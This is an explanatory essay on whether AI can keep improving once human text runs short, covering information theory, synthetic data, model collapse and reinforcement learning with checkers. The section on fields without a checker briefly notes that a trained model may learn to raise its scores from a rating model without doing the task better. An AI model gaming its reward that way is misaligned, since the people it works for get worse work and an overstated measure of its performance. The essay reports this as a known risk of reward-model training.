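In the mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues, Llama 3.2 began with an average score of 24.3 percent. Ordinary training on 4 billion tokens of selected mathematics text added 6.3 points. Smaller batches and repeated passes added another 5.2 points, and ensembling added 4.8. Suitable data, with the compute to train on it, therefore accounted for about 40 percent of the gain, and better use of the same data accounted for the rest. One experiment in one subject is a poor guide to the proportions in frontier models, and outsiders cannot easily do the same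 calculation for models whose developers keep their training data secret.

How soon a shortage of text would slow progress depends partly on where past progress came from. If it came largely from finding and selecting better text, progress could slow once developers have found most of the good text, even while plenty of ordinary text remains. If it came mainly from better training methods, progress could continue on the text developers already have.

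## Whether models can learn anything new from data they generate

When human text runs short, developers can train a model on text written by its predecessor, which can produce trillions of tokens cheaply. One objection is that the predecessor learned everything it knows from human text, so its own writing can only pass on the same information. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, formalizes this objection.

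### The data-processing inequality

The theorem uses mutual information, I(X; Y), which measures in bits how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. Let X be some fact about the world, Y the human text that bears on it, and Z the text that a model writes after training on Y. The model has no other contact with the world, so Z depends on X only through Y. X, Y and Z then form a chain, and

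I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof takes a few lines. The information that Y and Z together give about X divides up in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The term I(X; Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero in a Markov chain X → Y → Z, which leaves I(X; Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z). The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) cannot exceed I(X; Y).

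For example, suppose it rains on half of all days and a diary records the weather correctly 90 percent of the time. The diary carries 0.53 bits about each day's weather, out of a possible 1. If a copyist then gets 10 percent of the entries wrong, the copy carries 0.32 bits. A perfect copy would carry 0.53 bits, and no rewritten version of the diary could carry more.

The theorem applies only while the chain is closed. If a person or an instrument corrects the model's output, the corrected text can contain more information about X than Y did. Mutual information also doesn't measure how much computation is needed to extract the information. For example, a thousand-digit product of two large primes determines both primes, but no existing computer could find them.

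Even critics of self-improving AI accept this second point. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate it with a single mark that lies somewhere in a row of n positions. A learner that has inspected k of them has, on average, this much information about where the mark is:

log₂ n − ((n − k)/n) × log₂(n − k)

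With 1,024 positions, that is 0 bits at the start, 5.5 bits halfway through and 10 bits at the end. The row never changes, so the learner gains information only by working through it.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is an extreme case of the same gap. The rules of chess fit on a page, the training program is short, and a small program can generate the random numbers used in training. By the standard measures, AlphaZero's practice games and trained network therefore contain little more information than the rules and these programs. Yet the network holds megabytes of learned parameters, which encode openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions. It plays better than any human whose games are on record.

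The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so the inequality doesn't limit how well a system can play. AlphaZero needed compute to work out what the rules imply, but no further facts. This refutes the general claim that a model can never exceed the skill in its training data. However, chess is a favourable case because its rules are exact and a program can score every finished game. Automatic scoring also makes it possible for models to learn from checked attempts in mathematics and coding.

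### Information that a limited learner can use

In 2020 Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that counts only the information a given set of models can use. They called it predictive V-information, where V is the set of models:

I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X | Y)

The V-information that Y carries about X is how much seeing Y reduces the lowest average error, in bits, that any model in a class V can achieve when predicting X. An encrypted weather report contains all the information in the original, but it has zero V-information about the weather if no model in V can break the cipher. Decrypting the report raises its V-information, so processing data can increase what a limited learner can use.

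Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, object that this measure limits the compute for using a model but ignores the compute for finding it through training. It also measures how predictable something is, and they wanted to know how much structure a learner takes in. Their alternative starts with all programs that can assign probabilities to the data Y within a compute limit T, and picks the program P that minimises

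|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(Y)]

|P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to write down the data with the help of the program's predictions. The length of the best program is the data's epiplexity. The second term, at its value for that program, is the part that still looks random to a learner with this much compute. Random digits have low epiplexity because a longer program would not predict them any better, and a simple repeating pattern has low epiplexity because a short program predicts it perfectly.

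Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final value. This area is small for random data, because the loss never falls, and for trivial data, because the loss falls at once. It is large when the loss falls steadily over a long stretch of training.

One of their experiments used cellular automata, in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. They applied a rule 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

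| Rule | Course of training | Apparent randomness | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Loss falls almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | No progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Loss keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three rules are equally short and take the same compute to run, but only rule 54 produced much for a model to learn. Computation can therefore create learnable structure from almost nothing, though it often creates only noise or repetition. The experiments support this better than the paper's proofs do. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that a short program can create large amounts of apparent randomness. For structure, they prove only that the epiplexity of some data grows at least logarithmically with the data's length, which guarantees very little structure.

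Another experiment tested the belief that a model trained to imitate data can at best match the process that produced them. Ilya Sutskever gives a murder mystery as a counterexample. The author may choose the murderer before writing the book, but a model that predicts the name just before the detective reveals it has to infer it from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version from random sequences of eight symbols, in which a table gives the probability of each symbol following another. They showed the model part of the table, followed by a sequence generated from the whole table. The model learned to use the visible part and to estimate the missing part from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequences does no estimating.

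Even reordering the data can change what a model learns from it. In one experiment, models were trained on online chess games, either with the moves before the final board position or with the board first. Both versions contain the same information, but the games were harder to predict with the board first. The loss was higher, and so was the estimated epiplexity. After further training, the models did equally well on chess puzzles, but the board-first model was much better at judging how far ahead one side was. A lower loss therefore does not always mean that a model has learned more.

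Epiplexity counts all structure, whether or not it is useful for a later task. Finzi and colleagues find that a fixed dataset contains a finite amount of it, even with unlimited compute. If the loss follows the Chinchilla scaling law, the maximum grows with the number of tokens to the power 1 − b, where b is the law's data exponent. With the corrected value of 0.3658 for b, ten times as much text would contain about 4.3 times as much learnable structure. Generating new data might get round this limit if the generator can produce structure that the original text does not make easy to learn. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes an attempt to do this, in which a generator is rewarded when training on its output lowers a second model's loss on the generated text collected so far.

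### How much past data can speed up new tasks

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) measure the value of data by the time it saves in solving a task. They consider only tasks where a program can check the answer. A system could solve any such task without training by trying every possible answer, but this would usually take far too long. A result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff shows that a universal search method needs at most 2^L times as long as the best specialised solver, where L is the length of that solver in bits. For a solver only 100 bits long, the factor is about 10^30.

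Training supplies some of those bits in advance. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the data share with the solution. If the data supply 80 of the 100 bits, the factor drops to 2^20, or about a million. They also prove that the logarithm of the speed-up cannot exceed the length of the shortest program that describes the source of the data.

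In practice, this second bound places almost no limit on learning from synthetic data, even though a simple generator contains little information. A source that takes 1,000 bits to describe could in principle allow a speed-up of 2^1000, far more than any real search could need. Real training may fall well short of the bound, but the bound itself doesn't prevent a model from learning a great deal from a game with simple rules.

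Achille and Soatto describe this kind of learning as doing computation in advance, and synthetic data can help in the same way. One model uses a lot of compute to work something out, and training stores the result in the next model's parameters, so that model can start from there.

### Imitation needs outside correction

Zenil and colleagues first published their paper in January 2026, and the revised version withdraws some of its stronger claims. Their central argument concerns a model R that learns only to imitate the output of an earlier model Q. Its expected loss is

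H(Q) + KL(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the unpredictability of Q's output, which R cannot change. KL(Q‖R) measures how far R's predictions differ from Q's and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Perfect training therefore produces a copy of Q. If the successor is better than Q, the improvement must come from something besides imitation, such as a filter, a test, a search or new data.

This argument is sound, and AlphaZero does not contradict it, because the rules of chess determine who won regardless of what the network predicts. The accompanying experiment adds less. The researchers had a program guess 48 hidden rules that generate sequences of zeros and ones, starting from eight known digits. When the program treated its own predictions as evidence, it got 53.8 percent of later digits right after 14 rounds, barely better than chance. When the researchers supplied one true digit per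 round instead, it reached 99 percent, or 100 percent if it could choose which digit to see. These versions received more data about the hidden rule, so they would be expected to do better.

Zenil and colleagues also tested 26 language models of up to 35 billion parameters on short digit sequences, comparing them with an ideal predictor that considers many programs that could have produced a sequence and favours the short ones. Their reference version of this predictor never falls more than 3.32 bits behind a simple code based on counting digits, while the median language model fell 36.5 bits behind on its worst 24-digit sequence. This is evidence that next-token training does not by itself produce ideal inference, but developers train these models for work very different from predicting bare digits.

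The paper concludes that self-improvement requires "symbolic model synthesis", which means building and testing explicit models such as programs, equations or causal diagrams. It defines the term by what a system does, so a neural network that writes and tests programs qualifies, and it describes two frontier systems, Fable and Astra, as already doing some of this. This definition doesn't rule out current methods, which include reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The paper disagrees with the optimists mainly about whether good enough checks exist in open-ended fields such as science, where a system may also have to invent the tests.

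### Model collapse

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the one before. Rare content disappeared and the outputs became more alike, an effect that became known as model collapse. Tramel (2026), an NVIDIA researcher, stresses in the Berkeley lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining* that each generation's output replaced the earlier data in this study. Many people took the result to mean that synthetic data would ruin AI models.

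Zenil and colleagues show how the loss happens in a much simpler model, in which each generation copies the frequencies it finds in N samples from the previous one. Diversity, measured as the chance that two random samples differ, shrinks by an average of 1/N of its current value per generation. With 1,000 samples per generation, about 37 percent of it remains after 1,000 generations. A rare word missing from one generation's sample can never come back.

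Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that collapse does not occur if developers keep the real data and add synthetic data to it. The simple model helps to explain why. If real data make up a share α of the mix in one generation, the remaining error is multiplied by 1 − α. If the share is 1/2 in the first generation, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1 percent of the original error remains after 99 generations, even though real data are by then 1 percent of the mix. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. These figures ignore sampling noise, which stays small only if each generation has enough samples.

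The original experiment discarded human text, which developers have no reason to do, so it is a poor guide to their practice. A milder risk comes from the web, where AI may already write a third to a half of new content. Developers can keep older archives that are mostly free of AI text, but these contain nothing about recent events.

### Synthetic text in pre-training

Early attempts to make synthetic training data relied on invented textbooks. According to Tramel, Microsoft trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1 on about 7 billion tokens of them in 2023, and it rivalled models ten times larger on a coding test. By 2024, Phi-4 used about 400 billion synthetic tokens, 40 percent of its training data. The method is hard to extend much further because developers have to list everything a model should know, and they tend to miss things that users take for granted. Microsoft went back to mixing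 in web text.

Rephrasing avoids this problem. A model rewrites existing web pages in other words or formats, such as questions and answers, while keeping the facts. Nobody has to list topics, because the web already covers an enormous range of them. Pratyush Maini and colleagues found in 2024 that 85 billion rephrased tokens were as useful for training as about 300 billion tokens of ordinary web text. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC dataset contains 1.9 trillion synthetic tokens, and Tramel reports that later projects, including Alibaba's Qwen3, have used trillions of them.

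In a 2025 study, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare synthetic data with web text. Purely synthetic data did no better than ordinary web text. Models trained on a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Large shares of textbook-style synthetic data made models worse, but rephrased data did not.

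When models generate training data, variety matters more than volume. Developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 found that training once on ten different rephrasings worked at least as well as training ten times on one. In BeyondWeb, a 2025 project by Maini and colleagues, models trained on continuations of web text scored 46.2 percent, while those trained on varied rephrasings scored 50.4 percent. This fits the argument that plain imitation adds little. In another study, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on timelines, concept maps and other study aids recalled rare facts as well as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

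The generator does not have to be very capable. BeyondWeb found no significant difference between text from generators with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the generator with the worst benchmark scores produced the best training data. A better generator should help more if the benefit came mainly from its own knowledge, so these results suggest that rephrasing helps by making the information in the source text easier to learn. A small generator also uses less compute. Tramel estimates that even a 12-billion-parameter model could write 1.9 trillion tokens with about 15 percent of the compute needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on the full 6.3-trillion-token dataset.

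If a 5- to 10-fold gain held for frontier models and reduced the human text needed by the same factor, it would delay running out of text by about two to two and a half years at the historical growth rate. This estimate is optimistic because a model that reaches a given performance sooner may not end up performing better. The gain is also untested at the necessary scale. Nemotron-CC's synthetic part equals about 2 percent of the 100 trillion distinct tokens of usable human text, and nobody has yet trained a model on all of that text. NVIDIA sells the chips that generate synthetic data, so it has an interest in the method's success.

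### Consequences and unrecorded facts

Tramel gives the example of rephrasing a sentence that says California generated about 285 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2019. Ten versions of the sentence may help a model remember the figure, and a model that knows other figures can calculate with it, but no number of versions will reveal how much California generated in 2020. The model could guess by extending the trend, but the inequality implies that its guess can't contain more information about the 2020 figure than the older records do.

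The rules of chess determine the best move in a position, and the axioms of a mathematical system determine which proofs are valid. A model can generate data that expose such consequences and learn from them, because the data processing inequality limits only what it can learn about facts that its inputs leave open. Many scientific questions fall between the two. Finzi and colleagues point out that a simulation of the basic laws of physics could in principle replace natural data, but it would probably require more compute than any physical system could provide. The simulation would also need the initial state of the world as an input, which computation cannot supply.

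Facts of this kind can only come from measurement. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich, 2026) makes the same point about physics experiments: no later analysis can recover information that the detector did not capture. For superintelligence, this means that a closed supply of data puts no general limit on skill, but it does limit knowledge of unrecorded facts, however much text a model writes for itself.

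## Learning by trial and error where answers can be checked

Running a model's program against a set of tests shows whether that particular program works, which is information the model's training text did not spell out. Such checks provide the outside correction that learning by imitation lacks, and training on their results is the main method behind today's reasoning models.

### How the training works

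A common version of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, called GRPO, repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of attempts at one problem, for example 16.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The training program works out each attempt's advantage, A = (r − m)/s, where m is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
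4. The program adjusts the parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 4 of the 16 attempts pass, m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. Each pass has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, including those in a wrong turn the model later corrected.

If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this happens most often on problems just beyond a model's ability, where it has the most to learn.

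People still supply most of the problems, and in mathematics they often supply an answer key too. An answer key only covers problems that somebody has already solved, though what a model learns from them may carry over to others. Proof checkers and software tests are less limited, because a checker such as Lean can accept a proof that no human has found, and tests can show that a program works even if nobody knew how to write it.

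### How many bits an attempt is worth

If a model passes a problem with probability p, one pass-or-fail result carries on average at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, at a pass rate of 50 percent. A pass on a hard problem is worth more than that, but passes are then so rare that the average drops.

| Pass rate | Average bits per attempt | Bits from a single pass | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
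|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.002% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 | 98% |

Pre-training gives a model a signal at every token, while reinforcement learning gives one only after a whole attempt. In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimates that each token of text provides at most 16 bits of information early in pre-training, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. A reasoning model may write over 10,000 tokens before its answer is marked right or wrong, which comes to less than 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than in pre-training. For tasks that take a person hours, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens, which makes the difference about 3 million times. These figures assume a 50 percent pass rate. At 1 percent, the difference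 is 12 times larger.

The experiments in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* are consistent with this. LoRA leaves a model's parameters fixed and trains a small add-on. The smallest add-on for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters, less than 0.04 percent of the number in the model, yet in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems it did as well as training the whole model. The run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the checker supplied at most 320,000 bits, which even the smallest add-on could store. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, on 5.3 million attempts, which by the same count supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Pre-training would supply that many in about 1.8 million tokens, the length of some fifteen novels.

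Yet those few bits helped turn an ordinary language model into a strong reasoner, so the number of bits is a poor guide to how much ability will change. Picking one behaviour out of a million takes only 20 bits. If a pre-trained model has a useful but rare habit, such as checking its own work, a little feedback can make it routine. Ord accepts much of this, noting that information about whether a model succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to that task, whereas the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board is worth almost nothing. His figures are also upper limits on what a model could learn from each kind of training, and real models may learn less from both.

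Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's published results to argue that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from letting a model reason with 100 times more. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that there is little data behind this ratio, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

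### Richer feedback

Partial credit is the simplest way for a model to learn more from each attempt. A program that passes seven of ten tests can earn 0.7 instead of 0, so the model can improve before it writes a program that passes all ten.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained models to produce one exact film quotation. With a pass-or-fail reward, a model that already produced the quotation about 3.5 percent of the time learned to do it reliably, while one that started at about 0.5 percent never did. A reward for getting closer to the quotation, letter by letter, could teach behaviour that the original model was extremely unlikely to produce. But nobody could write such a reward for an unsolved problem, because it requires knowing the target in advance. The partial credit they gave for a mathematics problem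 likewise came from five steps of a known solution.

Software tests need less prior knowledge because they specify what a program should do, not how. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, invented a programming language based on an old puzzle game about sorting robots, so that no solutions could have appeared in the training text. A model with 4 billion parameters failed every problem in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions produced no improvement. Rewarding each test passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then levelled off with almost no complete solutions. When the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the model solved under 1 percent of the problems for another 450 steps, then suddenly learned to solve nearly all of them.

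Error messages carry more information than a score because they can show which line failed and why. In self-distillation, the model rereads its attempt together with the error message, and training moves its original predictions towards the ones it makes after seeing the message. Like distillation from a stronger model, this gives a signal at every token, but it doesn't require a stronger model. Thinking Machines has reported that distillation from a stronger model can be 50 to 100 times faster than learning from final results, but a frontier laboratory may have no stronger model to learn from.

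### New ability or more reliable ability

If this training only makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce, pre-training, and therefore human text, still sets the limit. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 72 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

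When given one attempt at each problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning beat the base models they started from. The base models caught up somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts and then overtook them, in mathematics, coding and visual problems. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Lucky guesses do not explain the base models' success, since the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 school mathematics problems that the base model rarely solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

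Better reliability can still matter a lot. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes a task of 20 independent steps about 1 percent of the time, while a model that is right 99 percent of the time at each step completes it 82 percent of the time. By Yue's measure, the first model could already do the task, but nobody could use it for a long project without a way to recognise its rare successes.

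Two later comparisons support Yue and colleagues. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 published models with the models they started from. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit or answering correctly more often. Problems that the starting model had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Of 144 physics problems that only the newer models solved, 3.5 percent held up on closer checking. But all 20 started from models that already reasoned at length, which may have left less room for improvement. In a practitioners' report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), the base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solved 19. The team therefore cancelled a longer run, though it had not tried the recipe that others claim produces larger gains.

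Mingjie Liu and colleagues proposed that recipe, ProRL, in 2025. It trains for longer, on more varied tasks, and periodically resets the reference model that the trained model must stay close to. They reported that the trained model solved problems the base model could not solve even with many attempts. Sun and colleagues note that the clearest gains came on letter puzzles where the base model was weak.

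Controlled experiments give better evidence of new ability, because the researchers know what the model has seen. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on the single steps of a symbol puzzle. They then gave it puzzles whose step-by-step solution was too long for its token limit. With 1,024 attempts, the original model solved 17.5 percent of the test puzzles and none in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, 16 attempts were enough to solve hard puzzles reliably. The model had learned valid shortcuts that merged several steps into one, and it reused them on new puzzles. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) reports a similar result for image generators. For 31 prompts, one model never arranged the objects as asked in 32 tries at each. After training, it did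 so 93 percent of the time.

Yue's curves are compatible with these results because they show averages, which can hide gains and losses that cancel out. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training and found that the model became able to solve some that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. According to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), a trained model begins its solutions in far fewer ways than its base model, even when both solve nearly every problem. This suggests that part of the narrowing is a loss of variety that better training could prevent.

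*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found, in experiments mostly on a model with 1 billion parameters, that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of solvable problems only if the model had first been trained to imitate worked solutions. Applied directly to the pre-trained model, reinforcement learning improved results at both 1 and 32 attempts. That earlier stage doesn't fully explain Yue's findings, because Yue and colleagues also skipped it in mathematics and the base models still solved more problems. However, they tested with many more attempts, and the Qwen models they mainly used had already been trained on a lot of mathematics.

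*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. The effect of training depends on which skills a model has and on whether it ever combines them into a full solution.

| What the model can do beforehand | What reinforcement learning is likely to do |
|---|---|
| Has the component skills and sometimes solves the whole problem | Make success more frequent |
| Has the component skills but almost never combines them | Teach the combination, if some attempts succeed or earn partial credit |
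| Lacks some component skills | Little, until other training supplies them |

Qu's experiments with three small models support the second row. Models that had mastered every component could still fail to improve if no complete solution turned up in training. A modest number of worked examples combining the components fixed this. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports the same pattern. After seeing two-part problems, a model learned by reinforcement to solve problems with three to five parts. Without those examples, it made no progress even though it had all the separate skills.

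The first few successes therefore matter a great deal. Cai and colleagues provided them by adding 20 worked solutions from a teacher model in each of three rounds of training. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas it fell by 0.5 points under ordinary reinforcement learning. A frontier model would have to get its first successes without a teacher model, through methods such as partial credit, easier versions of the same problem, or far more attempts. Making more attempts can take a great deal of computation. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it has to write about 10 billion tokens for every success.

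Some gains may not come from the checker. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards could improve the mathematics scores of certain Qwen models. Clay and colleagues explain that training on a narrow set of problems can strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, which for these models was often to give the right answer. An improved score is therefore weak evidence of new ability unless the researchers also test what the base model could do.

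### Mathematics in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Results from frontier models are harder to interpret because the developers don't publish their training methods, but the results show how far the approach has progressed.

Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch introduced it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. Epoch later found errors across the benchmark and published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on that version in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not perfectly comparable because of the correction, but it cannot account for most of a rise that large.

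Mathematicians wrote these problems and knew the answers, so a high score shows expert skill rather than new knowledge. OpenAI claims new knowledge in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), a release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include formal proofs in Lean. Readers don't have to trust the model or OpenAI to accept a proof that Lean has checked, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and that the result is worth having. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

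If even a modest part of the release holds up, the skill shown in human writing does not limit how good AI can become at mathematics. But the results cannot settle the dispute over reinforcement learning, because the model's success may be partly due to pre-training, the compute it used while reasoning, or a search through many attempts. Which of these contributed hardly matters for the larger question, since they are all part of current methods.

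### Fields without a checker

Mathematics and programming are unusual because answers can be checked quickly, fairly reliably and with few resources. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" in fields where the right answer is ambiguous. In those fields, developers can train a second model to predict human ratings and use its scores as rewards, but then the feedback comes from human judgement again. The model being trained may also learn to get higher scores without doing the task better.

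Skills learned in one checkable field might transfer to others. Yang's comparison gives some evidence that they do. The models had trained almost entirely on mathematics, but Yang also tested them on physics. In all 16 cases where token limits were not a problem, accuracy on finished physics answers rose, by an average of about 3 percentage points. The two fields are similar, though, since physics problems need much of the same mathematics and also have definite answers.

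Transfer is weaker when a problem needs a new approach. Sun and colleagues trained models to write simulations of bouncing balls, and the models did fairly well on harder versions and on combinations of familiar features. They did worst when the solution required a different idea, such as noticing that certain starting positions make the motion repeat exactly. *OMEGA* (2025) found accuracy near zero on most mathematics problems that called for a new strategy. Both tests used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the weakness may have shrunk.

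Ord expects the narrowness to persist. Pre-training covers every subject people write about, so a developer who wants a better programmer also gets a model that knows more about Chinese history, whereas reinforcement learning improves what the developer chose to train. He recalls that DeepMind's early game-playing systems could become superhuman at one game, but this training usually made it harder for them to learn another. Language models start from a much broader base, and Bansal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning in mathematics left their model's other abilities almost unchanged. The model kept those abilities but did not gain the general improvement that more pre-training used to bring. If the narrowness persists, developers would need practice tasks and checks for each new kind of work, and for many jobs these hardly exist.

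### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, propose training systems on feedback from sources other than automatic checkers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data cannot contain discoveries people have not yet made, and that systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example from mathematics is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

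For other fields, Silver and Sutton suggest using measurements of the world as rewards. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and activity, and a system that designs materials could learn from the measured strength of a sample. The user would set a general goal, and the system would adjust how much each measurement counts based on the user's satisfaction. They also want these systems to learn over months or years instead of treating each conversation as a separate episode.

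The proposal keeps reinforcement learning but changes much of the approach around it, so it would redirect current methods as well as extend them. Its rewards are less reliable than a proof checker's. For example, a person's heart rate can fall because they are fitter or because they are ill, so a system that optimises heart rate may not improve their health.

Slow feedback is another problem. Ord quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who asks what happens when a model has to learn to manage month-long projects and gets one bit of feedback per month. Silver and Sutton answer that a system in the world observes much more than its final reward. It can predict each measurement and learn from the error, which would restore something like the steady signal of pre-training. A health assistant could then learn from every night's sleep data, but it would still have to wait a night for each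 new set.

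## What children learn from, compared with machines

A young child gets feedback all day from looking at, handling and dropping things, and learns to talk from far less language than any chatbot is trained on. Yann LeCun begins his case against language models with the amount of data that reaches a child's eyes.

### LeCun's calculation

Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, goes through the calculation as LeCun explained it in an interview. (Gamble's investment firm backs his company.) By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and each fibre carries about one byte a second:

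16,000 hours × 3,600 = 5.76 × 10^7 seconds

5.76 × 10^7 seconds × 2 × 10^6 bytes a second = 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

A training set of 30 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, comes to 1.2 × 10^14 bytes. The arithmetic is right, and the two totals are almost equal.

The Decoder reports the same total but says the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second, which would give 1.15 × 10^15 bytes, ten times that total. The higher rate matches an older version of LeCun's argument, which the data scientist Tho Le recorded in *Model Distillation* in February 2025. In that version, each fibre carries ten bytes a second and the largest training sets hold only 10 trillion tokens, so the child has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language model. Other estimates for the optic nerves range from about 1 to 10 megabits a second. LeCun's newer rate is 16 megabits a second, so it is more plausible than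 his older one but may still be high.

LeCun draws the same conclusion from both versions: "We're never going to get to human-level AI by just training on text." He argues that a four-year-old knows how objects move, fall and break, while no robot can clear a dinner table. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he adds that video is redundant but full of information about how the world works.

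The amount of data alone might have explained the difference when the child had 50 times more, but it can't if the amounts are equal. The argument now depends on a byte of vision teaching more about the physical world than a byte of text. In *Learning Abstractions*, an interview for the journal *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that most six-month-olds have not yet worked out that all unsupported objects fall, but ten-month-olds have. At 11 waking hours a day, ten months of vision comes to about 2.4 × 10^13 bytes, a fifth of the text used to train a large language model. So receiving fewer bytes than a baby can't explain what language models lack.

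### How many of the bytes matter

Raw bytes are a poor measure of usable information. A child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 120 megabytes by LeCun's count and learns almost nothing from them. According to Le, LeCun replies that self-supervised learning needs redundancy, since a system can learn by predicting one part of its data from another only if the parts are related. That is true, but comparing byte counts is still misleading, because the more one moment of video resembles the next, the less new structure each extra hour contains.

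By contrast, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that the human senses take in about a billion bits a second, while human behaviour runs at about 10. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the lower figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For example, a fast typist hits about ten keys a second. English text carries roughly one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. How hard the typist presses each key doesn't count towards this rate, because it doesn't change the text.

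| What to count | Rate | Total in 16,000 waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| All the senses, at a billion bits a second | 125 megabytes a second | 7.2 × 10^15 bytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's older rate | 20 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10^15 bytes |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's newer rate | 2 megabytes a second | 1.2 × 10^14 bytes |
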